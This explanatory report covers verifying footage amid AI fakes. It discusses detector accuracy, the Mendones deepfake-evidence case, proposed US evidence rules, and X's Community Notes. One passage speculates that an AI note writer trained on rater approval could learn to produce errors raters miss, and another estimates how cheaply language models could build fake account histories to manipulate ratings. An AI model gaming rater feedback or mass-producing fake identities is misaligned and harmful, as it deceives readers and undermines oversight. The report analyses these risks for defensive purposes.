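The Star Tribune's Jake Steinberg said that when officials then released a photograph of the gun they said they had taken from Pretti, people immediately asked whether it was real. ABC News found that the gun seemed to match the one in the bystanders' videos, so the photograph was probably real, but the government needed its critics' footage to make it believable.

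### What detectors and the human eye add

Reporters can also run a clip through a forensic detector. Developers train most of these programs on large collections of real and synthetic files. A clip that the program flags as fake is more likely to be fake if fakes are common among the files it checks.

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 uploads, 1% of which are fake, with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items. The detector flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real items, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

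The same detector's alarms are much more likely to be correct in a newsroom that checks only items it already has reason to doubt. If half of those items are fake, 95% of the alarms are correct. A reporter who finds the original poster and confirms the location before using the software therefore has a better idea of how much to trust the result.

GIJN's article recommends trying several detectors. If two detectors made mistakes independently, and both flagged one of the 10,000 uploads, the chance that it was fake would rise from 16% to about 78%. But detectors trained on similar files may make the same mistakes, and a second flag would then add very little evidence.

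Even a good detector can help someone discredit genuine footage. Suppose a person ran this one on 18 genuine clips, about as many as the Times collected. If its mistakes were independent, it would have a 60% chance of flagging at least one. The person could then post only that result.

Footage from real conflicts is harder to assess than these figures would lead one to expect. In March 2023, WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with forensic experts. It takes some of the most difficult cases, including suspected deepfakes and recordings that someone has claimed are deepfakes, according to WITNESS's *Expression of interest*. The experts provide timely assessments that local reporters can use.

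WITNESS reports that some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give a reliable result in 36% of the cases analyzed. One cause was heavy compression, which can erase the traces that detectors rely on. Another was training data that didn't represent the kind of material being checked. These cases were unusually hard, so the failure rate for ordinary files should be lower, but a clip that reaches a newsroom through several messaging apps closely resembles the hard cases.

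Tech Policy Press' *Five things 2025 taught us about AI deception and detection* draws on the force's 2025 cases and finds that long, highly realistic videos are outpacing detection. For Brazil's October 2026 elections, WITNESS set up its first regional force, with Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts who should know the local material better.

Unaided viewers aren't a reliable substitute, as the tests with presidential speeches and the footage of Hmedti showed. But a trained reporter can check a picture against other facts, even without spotting any flaws in the image. Henk van Ess, who teaches online investigation, told GIJN that "60 to 70% of visual forensics is human, not tech". He suggests asking where a picture first appeared, whether the weather matches the date, whether the devices in it existed at the time and whether people move naturally.

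### Whether readers reward the care

This checking takes time and skilled staff, and newspapers can pay for it more easily if readers value it. The economist Filipe Campante suspected that AI fakes might increase demand for careful news. beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* quotes his reasoning that if trustworthiness becomes scarce, "then it becomes very valuable".

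Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large center-left German newspaper. They surveyed readers and showed a random subset how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. They then compared this group with the other respondents, using survey answers and records of what they did afterwards. The trial's registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), gives its dates as February 22 to April 22, 2025.

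The exercise raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. It lowered trust in news, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

Yet the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, which *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* equates to a drop of about a third in the rate at which subscribers left. Those two figures imply that the exercise reduced the number of subscribers leaving in that time from about 32 to about 21 per 1,000.

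People can lose some trust in a newspaper and still rely on it more if they lose even more trust in the alternatives. Suppose a reader thinks 80% of the pictures in a newspaper are genuine, compared with 60% on social media. If AI lowers these estimates to 77% and 40%, the reader trusts the newspaper less but has more reason to choose it over social media.

The result is encouraging for newspapers, and the study measured what people did as well as what they said. But the participants already read a serious newspaper, and the extra retention came from existing subscribers. The newspaper itself gave the warning, which may have made it seem honest to them. One of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, is a data scientist at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, so the newspaper had a stake in the result.

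But someone who never reads the newspaper might learn from the exercise only that pictures are unreliable, and become easier to persuade that a real one is fake.

The British experiment with real and AI-generated news photographs gives less reason for optimism. Adena and colleagues found that the choice of picture made little difference to average demand for the outlet's newsletter, and that participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from. A newspaper therefore can't expect readers to reward it much for paying a photographer.

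Partisan audiences are even harder to persuade. Vice President JD Vance shared Ross's phone video as proof that the officer had fired in self-defense. CNN said the same video raised new questions about the officer's tactics. Nobody disputed that the video was genuine, so better authentication would not have narrowed their disagreement. Newspapers can at least show enough of the footage for readers to judge. Smith said her team asked whether each clip was fair, whether it should be longer and whether they were cherry-picking.

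### When nobody independent was filming

These reconstructions depended on bystanders with phones. The day after Good's death, federal officers were involved in a shooting in Portland, Oregon. The Department of Homeland Security said a man had tried to "weaponize" his vehicle, much as it had said of Good. According to ABC11's *Newly obtained cellphone video shows moments before deadly ICE shooting*, it wasn't clear at the time whether any video of the Portland shooting existed.

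By mid-February, video had contradicted immigration officials' first accounts of at least five shootings, according to GBH's *Minnesota shooting of Venezuelan man is the latest where video evidence contradicts* (2026). That total excludes any inaccurate accounts of shootings without video, and it doesn't show how often officials told the truth.

On January 14, an ICE officer in Minneapolis shot Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis in the thigh. Prosecutors charged him and another Venezuelan man with assault, accusing them of beating the officer with a broom handle and a snow shovel. Prosecutors later asked a judge to dismiss the case because of new video evidence. WTOP cites a New York Times report that federal investigators could have watched footage of the incident within hours, but didn't until nearly three weeks after the men were charged.

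In the Good and Pretti cases, the federal government holds much of the evidence that bystanders could not record. Minnesota sued for access in March and began receiving material, including body-camera video, in July. By October the federal government had stopped sharing evidence, according to *Trump administration stopped sharing evidence in Good and Pretti killings* (Schoenbaum, 2026). The state is still seeking the officers' phones and recordings of key interviews, which might help show what the officers believed when they fired.

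## A fabricated video in court

A court can order a witness to hand over an original file, which a newsroom can only ask for. Courts can also question people under oath and punish them for lying. In September 2025, a California judge used some of these powers against two people who had submitted AI-generated testimony.

### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

Ariel and Maridol Mendones, representing themselves, were suing the property company Cushman & Wakefield over a housing dispute. In March 2025, they asked the Superior Court in Alameda County for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about the important facts. According to the law firm DDG, they supported the request with videos, photographs and screenshots of messages, which they presented as testimony or admissions. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine of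 the exhibits. Austin lists the nine in *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions*.

Two of the videos supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes the judge's complaint that the people in the fake videos "do not pause at moments where pauses are expected" and seem robotic. Their mouths also didn't match the words. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes a fuzzy face that hardly moved except for the lips, and a jarring cut after which the movements repeated. The plaintiffs had also submitted a clip that appeared to show the real Haas, so the judge could compare the videos with it.

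At a hearing on June 12, Maridol Mendones said that some witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she couldn't contact them. The judge wrote that this reinforced her suspicion, in a passage quoted by EDRM, an organization for specialists in electronic evidence. On July 11, the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits, submit declarations, and explain why she shouldn't end their case and refer them to the district attorney.

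eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her analysis of the metadata. According to the file, an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had recorded one of the Haas videos. The judge replied that Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, arrived only with iOS 18 and needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro. Maridol Mendones had apparently suggested that the phone's own AI explained the video's oddities.

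The metadata ruled out the innocent explanation unless it was false, and false metadata would have done little to help the plaintiffs. But the metadata didn't prove that the video was fake, since an old iPhone can record a real interview and anyone can edit metadata.

On September 9, the judge imposed a terminating sanction by dismissing the case with prejudice, which means the plaintiffs can't bring the same claims again. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved the video was AI-generated, but she refused on November 6, according to Briefly's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*. Despite the headline, no lawyer had submitted the video. Nobody seems to have reported an appeal.

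The plaintiffs' objection has some merit, because stiff faces and repeated movements are generally weak evidence that a video is fake. But the plaintiffs were asking the court to rely on the testimony, and they had several months to produce the witness or a believable account of the recording.

Futurism suggests that this may be one of the first documented cases of a party passing off a deepfake as authentic evidence, "or at least one that was caught". The case shows that a court will punish a fabrication it notices, but this video was crude even for 2025, and a better one might have gone unnoticed.

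### How a recording gets into evidence

US federal courts follow Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and California has a similar rule. The party offering a recording, called the proponent, must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the recording is what the proponent says it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. If so, the jury decides whether it is.

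National Law Review lists the usual ways to meet this standard. A witness with knowledge can vouch for the item, an expert or the jury can compare it with something already authenticated, or its distinctive characteristics can help identify it. If the clerk testifies that she filmed the mayor taking the envelope and that the video shows what she saw, the judge will normally admit it.

The other side can then ask about the chain of custody, meaning who has held the phone and the file since the recording. A gap usually reduces the weight jurors give the video rather than keeping it out of evidence. The mayor's lawyer can also cross-examine the clerk about where she stood, why she was there and whom she told. If she had forged the video, she would have to invent answers consistent with one another and with the phone's records, including backups and location history, which a court can order her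 to produce. A signed photograph like those Apple's sensor makes could support the clerk's account, but she would still have to explain what it shows.

If she lies, she risks prosecution for perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under federal law. The video may have cost nothing to make, but swearing to it is much riskier for a liar than for an honest witness.

In the example of the accused mayors, a video had an 18% chance of being genuine once fakes were easy to make. Suppose 40 of the 50 people who filmed genuine videos would testify and face questioning, but only nine of the 225 forgers would dare to. A video with a sworn witness then has an 82% chance of being genuine (40 out of 49), even if nobody can see a difference between the real and fake recordings.

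This depends on the witness knowing whether the recording is real. A man who receives a voicemail in his brother's cloned voice can truthfully swear that he recognizes the voice. He has no reason to fear a perjury charge, and cross-examination will only show that he is sincere. In a proposal for a new rule, the law professor Rebecca Delfino (2025) warned the committee that drafts the evidence rules that witness testimony and metadata checks may both fail to detect AI manipulation. Capra (2024), the committee's reporter, describes how this could lead to a wrong verdict. A deepfake could pass the lenient test in Rule 901, and the jury could then believe it because deepfakes are hard to detect.

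Fakes can also do harm before anyone cross-examines a witness. The Mendones plaintiffs submitted theirs at a stage that judges usually decide on paper. In Texas, a federal grand jury indicted a person after a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings. Defense lawyers don't take part in grand jury proceedings, so no one was there to question the recordings on the accused person's behalf. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation on the docket, and that the fabrication was revealed in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

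### Why throwing out the fake isn't enough

Judge Kolakowski could have ignored the fake exhibits and let the lawsuit continue, but that would have made faking evidence almost risk-free.

Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and has a 30% chance of succeeding on honest evidence, or 50% with an undetected fake. If the judge detects the fake and only excludes it, the plaintiff is back at 30%. The plaintiff loses nothing by trying, so faking is worthwhile however likely the judge is to detect it.

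If she dismisses the case instead, a plaintiff who gets caught also loses the 30% chance of winning honestly. If the probability of getting caught is q, the expected award from faking is $50,000 × (1 − q), compared with $30,000 from honesty. Faking stops being worthwhile once q is above 40%.

Dismissal is a weaker threat to a plaintiff with a bad case, who has little to lose. If the chance of winning honestly is only 5%, faking is worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught is above 90%. Deterring this plaintiff requires an additional penalty, such as a fine or prosecution. If the plaintiff considers that penalty as bad as losing $50,000, the threshold falls to 45%.

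These figures are invented, and people who fake evidence may not calculate so carefully. But the example shows why a court that can rarely detect fakes needs heavy penalties to deter them. It also shows why the court should require strong proof before imposing those penalties, since the same dismissal would seriously harm someone whose strange-looking video was real.

### Rule 707 and Rule 901(c)

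The federal committee, a group of judges, lawyers and academic advisers, has spent three years on two possible rules about AI. The rules deal with different problems, though people often discuss them together.

Proposed Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. A party might offer a program's conclusion that one artwork copies another, or a facial recognition match presented by an employee who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis. The output in these cases may be wrong even though nobody forged it, and a lawyer can't cross-examine software.

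A human expert who gave such an opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to AI output offered without an expert. After public comments, the committee revised its draft (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Under the revised version, the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate.

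Draft Rule 901(c) concerns deepfakes, where the parties dispute whether AI made the item. A party who says a recording is fabricated would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. Testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough, because the recording may have fooled the witness.

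In the mayor's case, a reasonable juror could believe a video with an 18% chance of being genuine, so the judge could admit it today. If the mayor produced real evidence of fabrication, the clip alone would not meet the higher standard, and the clerk would need her phone's records or a second witness.

Both rules could matter in one trial if a party wanted to use a deepfake detector, since the detector's score is also AI output. A judge deciding whether to admit the recording could consider the score more freely, because most evidence rules don't bind the judge in that decision. But Rule 707 would make it difficult to show the jury a score such as "97% fake" without an expert to defend it.

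Neither rule was close to adoption in late 2026. The committee had voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish Rule 707 for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. A year later, it decided not to advance the rule and agreed that the revised version would need another round of public comment to go forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee has never published Rule 901(c) for formal comment, and neither rule was among the amendments announced in August in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026).

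The committee scheduled a symposium for October to ask technology experts and lawyers whether it needs either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, stored in early November, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Neither rule would have applied to the Mendones case, because it was in a state court.

### Whether to wait

The committee has not acted on deepfakes mainly because few courts have had to deal with them. Only 15 of 931 judges (1.6%) surveyed by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The committee also argued in 2024 that courts had handled forged evidence adequately for years, as Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports. Judges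 already expect some proof from someone who says that a hacker altered a social media post.

Mendones partly supports this view, since the judge needed no new rule to deal with the fake. But the survey is weak evidence that deepfakes are rare in court, because it counts only the cases in which somebody raised the issue and misses any fake that fooled everyone. The committee learned of the Texas fabrication only because one judge mentioned it in a survey response.

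Waiting is also risky because a rule could not take effect quickly. The committee wants to keep a finished draft of Rule 901(c) "ready to go without delay", but an amendment would still have to go through public comment, two more judicial bodies, the Supreme Court and Congress. If fakes become common in the meantime, trial judges will have to improvise for years. Legal Tech Monitor's *As Deepfake Evidence Spreads, Rulemaking Efforts Stay Stuck in Development* (2026) reports that many judges see a need for guidance.

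Draft Rule 901(c) may not catch good fakes. The Mendones video repeated itself, had suspicious metadata and came with a real clip of the witness for comparison. Someone challenging a flawless fake may have no such evidence, and would then fail the draft's initial requirement even though the accusation was true.

Suppose 60% of the 225 innocent mayors and 10% of the 50 guilty ones can find enough evidence of fabrication to trigger the inquiry. The judge then examines 135 fakes and five genuine videos under the higher standard. The other 90 fakes and 45 genuine videos stay under the old standard. If fakes improve until only 20% of the innocent mayors can find such evidence, 180 fakes stay under the old standard. The draft would protect fewer people as the technology improved, although its supporters want the opposite.

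Dropping the initial requirement would be worse in another way, because any guilty mayor could make the clerk prove her video is genuine just by calling it fake. The draft is a reasonable compromise for clumsy fakes, but for good ones a judge has to rely on questioning the people who produced them.

The case for acting on Rule 707 is stronger, because AI output already reaches courts without expert testimony. The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant, arguing that existing rules on experts cover complex computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). But Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To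 Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

### Calling a genuine recording fake

The best-known attempt to use deepfakes as an excuse in court came from Tesla. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Model X, running on the company's Autopilot system, hit a highway barrier in California. His family sued and wanted to question Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, about his public statements on Autopilot's safety. Musk had said in a 2016 interview that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person could.

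Tesla's lawyers opposed the request. As Reuters reported in April 2023, they argued that Musk couldn't remember the details of the statements and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes. They didn't have to show that anyone had faked this interview, which he had given on stage in front of an audience.

Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling". She reasoned that it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility by claiming the recording might be fake. In a tentative ruling, she ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours about whether he had made the statements. The case settled in April 2024, shortly before trial.

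Her order would have made the denial much riskier. A lawyer can suggest in a filing that a recording might be fake without swearing to anything, but Musk would have had to say under oath whether he had spoken those words, and an audience could have contradicted him.

Other judges have kept vague accusations from reaching the jury, or undone their effects. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message. An appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the demonstration because the defense had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court overturned a judgment for the defense because the defense lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". In the denial experiments, by contrast, politicians caught lying did no worse than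 if they had stayed silent.

Most federal judges appear to agree that a bare accusation isn't enough. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the judges' survey that an objection supported only by the word "deepfake" will fail in most federal courtrooms. Canadian courts take a similar approach. Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) describes *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. In new guidance, the Canadian Judicial Council advises judges not to accept such a claim just because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without consideration.

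### Who can afford to prove it

Courts verify evidence slowly. Judge Kolakowski took about six months to get from the motion to the dismissal, even though the fake looked wrong from the start. If a fabricated video of the mayor appeared a week before an election, voters would have to decide long before anyone testified about it.

Proof is also expensive. Suppose a landlord submits a fake recording in a dispute over an $8,000 deposit, and a forensic expert would charge the tenant $10,000. The tenant would lose money by exposing the fake, unless the court made the landlord pay for the expert. Under Rule 901(c), the tenant could have trouble even with a genuine recording. A landlord who can pay for an expert could raise enough doubt to trigger the inquiry, and the tenant would then have to prove the recording was authentic.

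Free detection software might help courts, but it isn't ready. Maura Grossman co-leads a Canadian team building an open-source detector for courts, in which several algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-generated. Loriggio (2026), in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'*, reports that Grossman has tried it twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful.

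Until such tools improve, a party without money can still ask for the original file, demand that the witness appear and point out contradictions, as the judge did in Mendones. But the plaintiffs' fake was unusually bad, and a judge spotted it. A tenant facing a more convincing fake would have to know which questions to ask.

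## Community Notes and the problem of cheap identities

A fake on social media can reach most of its audience within a day, long before a court could examine it. X, formerly Twitter, leaves much of the checking to its users through a program called Community Notes. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm uses the ratings to choose which ones everyone sees. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar approaches.

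X looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, because a simple vote would mostly show which side had more voters. Their agreement is a kind of corroboration, but like the three videos of the mayor, it is weak evidence if one person is behind all of it.

### How X chooses which notes to show

Suppose someone posts an AI-generated video of the mayor taking the envelope, and a contributor writes a note saying that the video has an AI company's watermark. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the model that X fits to these ratings:

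predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is a global average that reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater term, i_u, measures how lenient the rater is, and the note term, i_n, measures how helpful the note is. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint factor, f_u and f_n. The product of these factors raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note lean the same way and lowers it if they lean opposite ways.

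X doesn't ask raters about their politics. The software adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, so raters who have agreed in the past end up with similar factors. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that left-leaning raters tend to have negative factors and right-leaning raters positive ones.

X uses the note term to decide whether to show the note. In 2022 the threshold was 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the code X published in June 2025, gives the basic rule as a note term above 0.4 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

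Suppose the mayor's supporters have a viewpoint factor of 1 and his opponents have a factor of −1. Suppose also that the global average is 0.2 and every rater is equally lenient, so the rater terms are zero. If 70% of each group call the note helpful, its viewpoint factor is 0 because both groups rate it the same. Its note term is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so X shows it.

Now suppose 90 opponents rate another note and all call it helpful, while ten supporters all reject it. To predict both camps' ratings correctly, the numbers must satisfy two equations:

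opponents: 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1

supporters: 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0

The solution is a note term of 0.3 and a viewpoint factor of −0.5, so the note stays hidden even though 90% of its raters found it helpful. It would have been shown under the program's original rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful.

If only opponents rate a note, and all of them like it, the note term and the viewpoint part must add up to 0.8, but any split between them fits the ratings equally well. The software chooses a split by penalizing large numbers, with a penalty five times as heavy on the note term as on the viewpoint factor. With many ratings, the note term comes out at about 0.13 and the viewpoint part at about 0.67. The model therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where the ratings allow it, so a note needs approval from both camps to get a high note term.

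This also gives each camp a near-veto. If 70% of the opponents but only 40% of the supporters accept a true note, its term is 0.35, so X doesn't show it.

### Accurate notes that arrive late

The notes seem mostly accurate, at least on subjects with good reference sources. Medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). But the AI-based checker in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) rejected 14% of people's "helpful" verdicts on health notes because it found the notes incorrect. Two human experts reviewed 89 such notes and found that some cited a source that didn't support the claim, while others misread the source or drew too broad a conclusion from it. A true claim with a poor citation would fail this stricter test, which may explain part of the gap.

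Notes also reduce sharing. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,753 received a visible note. It compared each noted post with a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared but never got a visible note themselves. After a note appeared, a post gained 45.7% fewer reposts than it would have otherwise. The effect was larger when the note's writer had flagged altered media, which is encouraging for a program that must handle deepfakes.

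Over a post's whole life, however, the reduction was only 11.4%, a quarter of the 45.7% reduction after a note appeared. This implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened by then. If the average note had appeared when half the reposts were still to come, it would have prevented about 23% of all reposts.

Most notes never appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) found that X showed 8.3% of the notes written in the program's first four years, up to January 2025, and that those notes appeared after an average delay of 26 hours. The post with the most notes, Donald Trump's mugshot from August 2023, had 90, and X showed none of them. The share of notes shown has risen only a little since, to 10.9% on the dashboard described in Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*.

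*Fact-check?* (2026), which covers 19,042 posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok to check, gives a better idea of what a missing note means. Contributors wrote a critical note on 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false, and X displayed one on 27.5% of those, so only about 7% of the posts judged false had a visible critical note. By the same calculation, about 1.6% of the posts that Grok judged true had one.

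On these figures, a false post is about 4.5 times as likely as a true one to have a visible note. But 93% of the false posts and 98% of the true ones had no visible note, so a missing note is almost no evidence that a post is true. Grok's verdicts are an imperfect standard, as its mistake about the McConnell photograph showed, but a missing note would still be weak evidence even if some of those verdicts were wrong.

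The volunteers also depend on professionals. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checkers in at least 5% of English notes, 7% of those rated helpful and only 1% of those rated unhelpful. These figures probably understate the dependence, because a note may link to a news report that relied on a fact-checker's work. Few volunteers could repeat the checking that newsrooms did in Minneapolis. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States when it introduced its own version of Community Notes, so it may have weakened a source that its volunteers need.

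### AI now writes half the visible notes

X admitted the first official AI note writer in September 2025. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator. The largest, called the Community Writer, belongs to SpaceXAI, which runs the program. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the Community Writer's developers, reports that in June the tool produced 52% of the visible notes while using 22% of the ratings. When it and another writer both proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time. The paper also reports that AI writers have raised the daily number of visible notes by 86%.

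Li and Bakker tested their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher, and right-leaning raters only about 0.01 higher. Raters also tended to find the AI's language more neutral and its sources better.

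Fewer of the AI notes became visible (13% compared with 18%), probably because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. By then, a human had often written a note and collected ratings for it. The AI also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. A note writer can check a claim about vaccines against published research, but may have no authority to consult about a picture that appeared an hour ago.

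Part of the Community Writer is a version of Grok that SpaceXAI trained on what raters had found helpful. Such training rewards accuracy only to the extent that raters notice errors, and *Beyond the Crowd* found that raters miss some. A machine that writes thousands of notes could become very good at producing the kind of mistake raters overlook.

Miller and colleagues answer this concern by pointing out that AI writers can only propose notes and that contributors still decide which ones appear. This safeguard is reasonable if the contributors are who they seem to be.

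### Why a bad name must be hard to drop

A newspaper can't easily abandon a ruined name, but the owner of a social media account can open another.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem with game theory in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players from a large population repeatedly meet at random. They can cooperate or cheat, and can change their names whenever they like, so a cheat who returns under a new name looks exactly like an honest newcomer.

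Suppose a trusted account earns its owner $100 a month, and a sensational fake would earn $300 once but ruin the account's reputation. If people trust newcomers as much as anyone else, the owner can post the fake, keep the $300, and go on earning $100 a month from a new account. If newcomers earn only $40 a month for their first six months, switching accounts costs the owner $360 in lost income, which is more than the fake would earn.

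Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. Honest newcomers pay the same $360, which is the social cost in the paper's title. Friedman and Resnick proved that if names are free and players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement, including one that welcomes strangers, can sustain significantly more cooperation than dues do.

X requires each new AI writer to pass quality checks on 50 trial notes before contributors see its notes. The writer can then submit up to ten notes a day, and up to 500 if enough of them succeed. Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 later submitted a note for rating.

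Human contributors face lighter requirements. They need an account that has been active for six months, a verified phone number and a clean record, and they must rate other people's notes well before they can write their own.

AI makes such dues cheaper for anyone who wants many accounts. Suppose a political consultant wants 100 accounts, each with six months of believable posts about football, gardening and local roadworks. Paying people $15 an hour to spend an hour a week on each account would take 2,600 hours and cost $39,000. Using a language model at $1 a month per account would cost $600. These prices are invented, but AI replaces the labor that used to account for most of the expense of a false history.

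AI can't backdate an account's history, because the platform records when each post went up. A forger who opens an account after the mayor's video appeared can't make the account look older than the video, much as a reference image can't predate Apple's time token. But a forger can open 100 accounts at once and wait the same six months for all of them, so account age is a good defense only against forgers who didn't plan ahead.

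Someone may have automated contributions to Community Notes well before X allowed it. Mohammadi and colleagues found that one contributor wrote 33,186 notes, more than anyone else, mostly warning about cryptocurrency scams. All of its notes on cryptocurrency linked to the same antivirus company's website. The researchers couldn't confirm that the account was automated, but it met the program's entry requirements and stayed in the program.

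### What fake raters could do

Bridging protects well against a crowd from one side. A thousand accounts with the same leaning can't push a false note past the threshold by themselves, because the model would attribute their approval to their shared viewpoint. Blocking a true note is easier, since it only requires breaking the agreement between the sides.

Truong and colleagues measured this danger by running X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20% of the raters worked together against notes with a particular leaning, X's algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted. Other notes were unaffected, so the program would have seemed to readers to be working. If the honest raters were polarized or chose notes according to their leaning, as few as 5% of raters working together could suppress nearly all the targeted notes.

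Community Notes removes raters whose verdicts often differ from the final result. In the simulations, this filter worked while bad raters were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters and consistently rated helpful notes down, they shifted the final result enough that the filter no longer detected them.

X's data from June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, so even 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts. Needing that many accounts should protect the program as a whole from most attackers, but it protects individual notes less, because half the human notes in Li and Bakker's study had 51 ratings or fewer. The simulated raters are also simpler than real ones, since a single number represents each person's viewpoint, so the percentages indicate a possible weakness in the design but don't predict what would happen in practice.

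Real people already organize to rate notes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a post by an account called Shadow of Ezra. The note became visible about three hours after someone proposed it. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Nobody has shown that the subscribers caused this, but reporters found at least 20 other such appeals from that channel and another. Someone with enough fake accounts could organize ratings without subscribers or a public appeal that reporters could find.

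### Making an identity cost something

A longer waiting period is the simplest remedy, but it shuts out people who join because of an event, and they may know the most about it. If the clerk who filmed the mayor opened an account that evening to correct a false caption, she would have to wait six months to contribute. A phone requirement excludes people without their own number and leaves a record that a government may be able to demand from the phone company.

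X could instead ask for a deposit on each account and keep it if the owner cheats. With a $20 deposit, 1,000 fake accounts would tie up $20,000. If X caught 30% of them, the operation would lose $6,000, which a well-funded campaign could afford. For an honest person in a poor country, $20 may be several days' pay.

Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees. A fee lets people trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps out anyone who gains little from taking part. That is a serious drawback for Community Notes, which relies on unpaid volunteers, because a fee would deter them more readily than it would deter someone with a scandal to hide.

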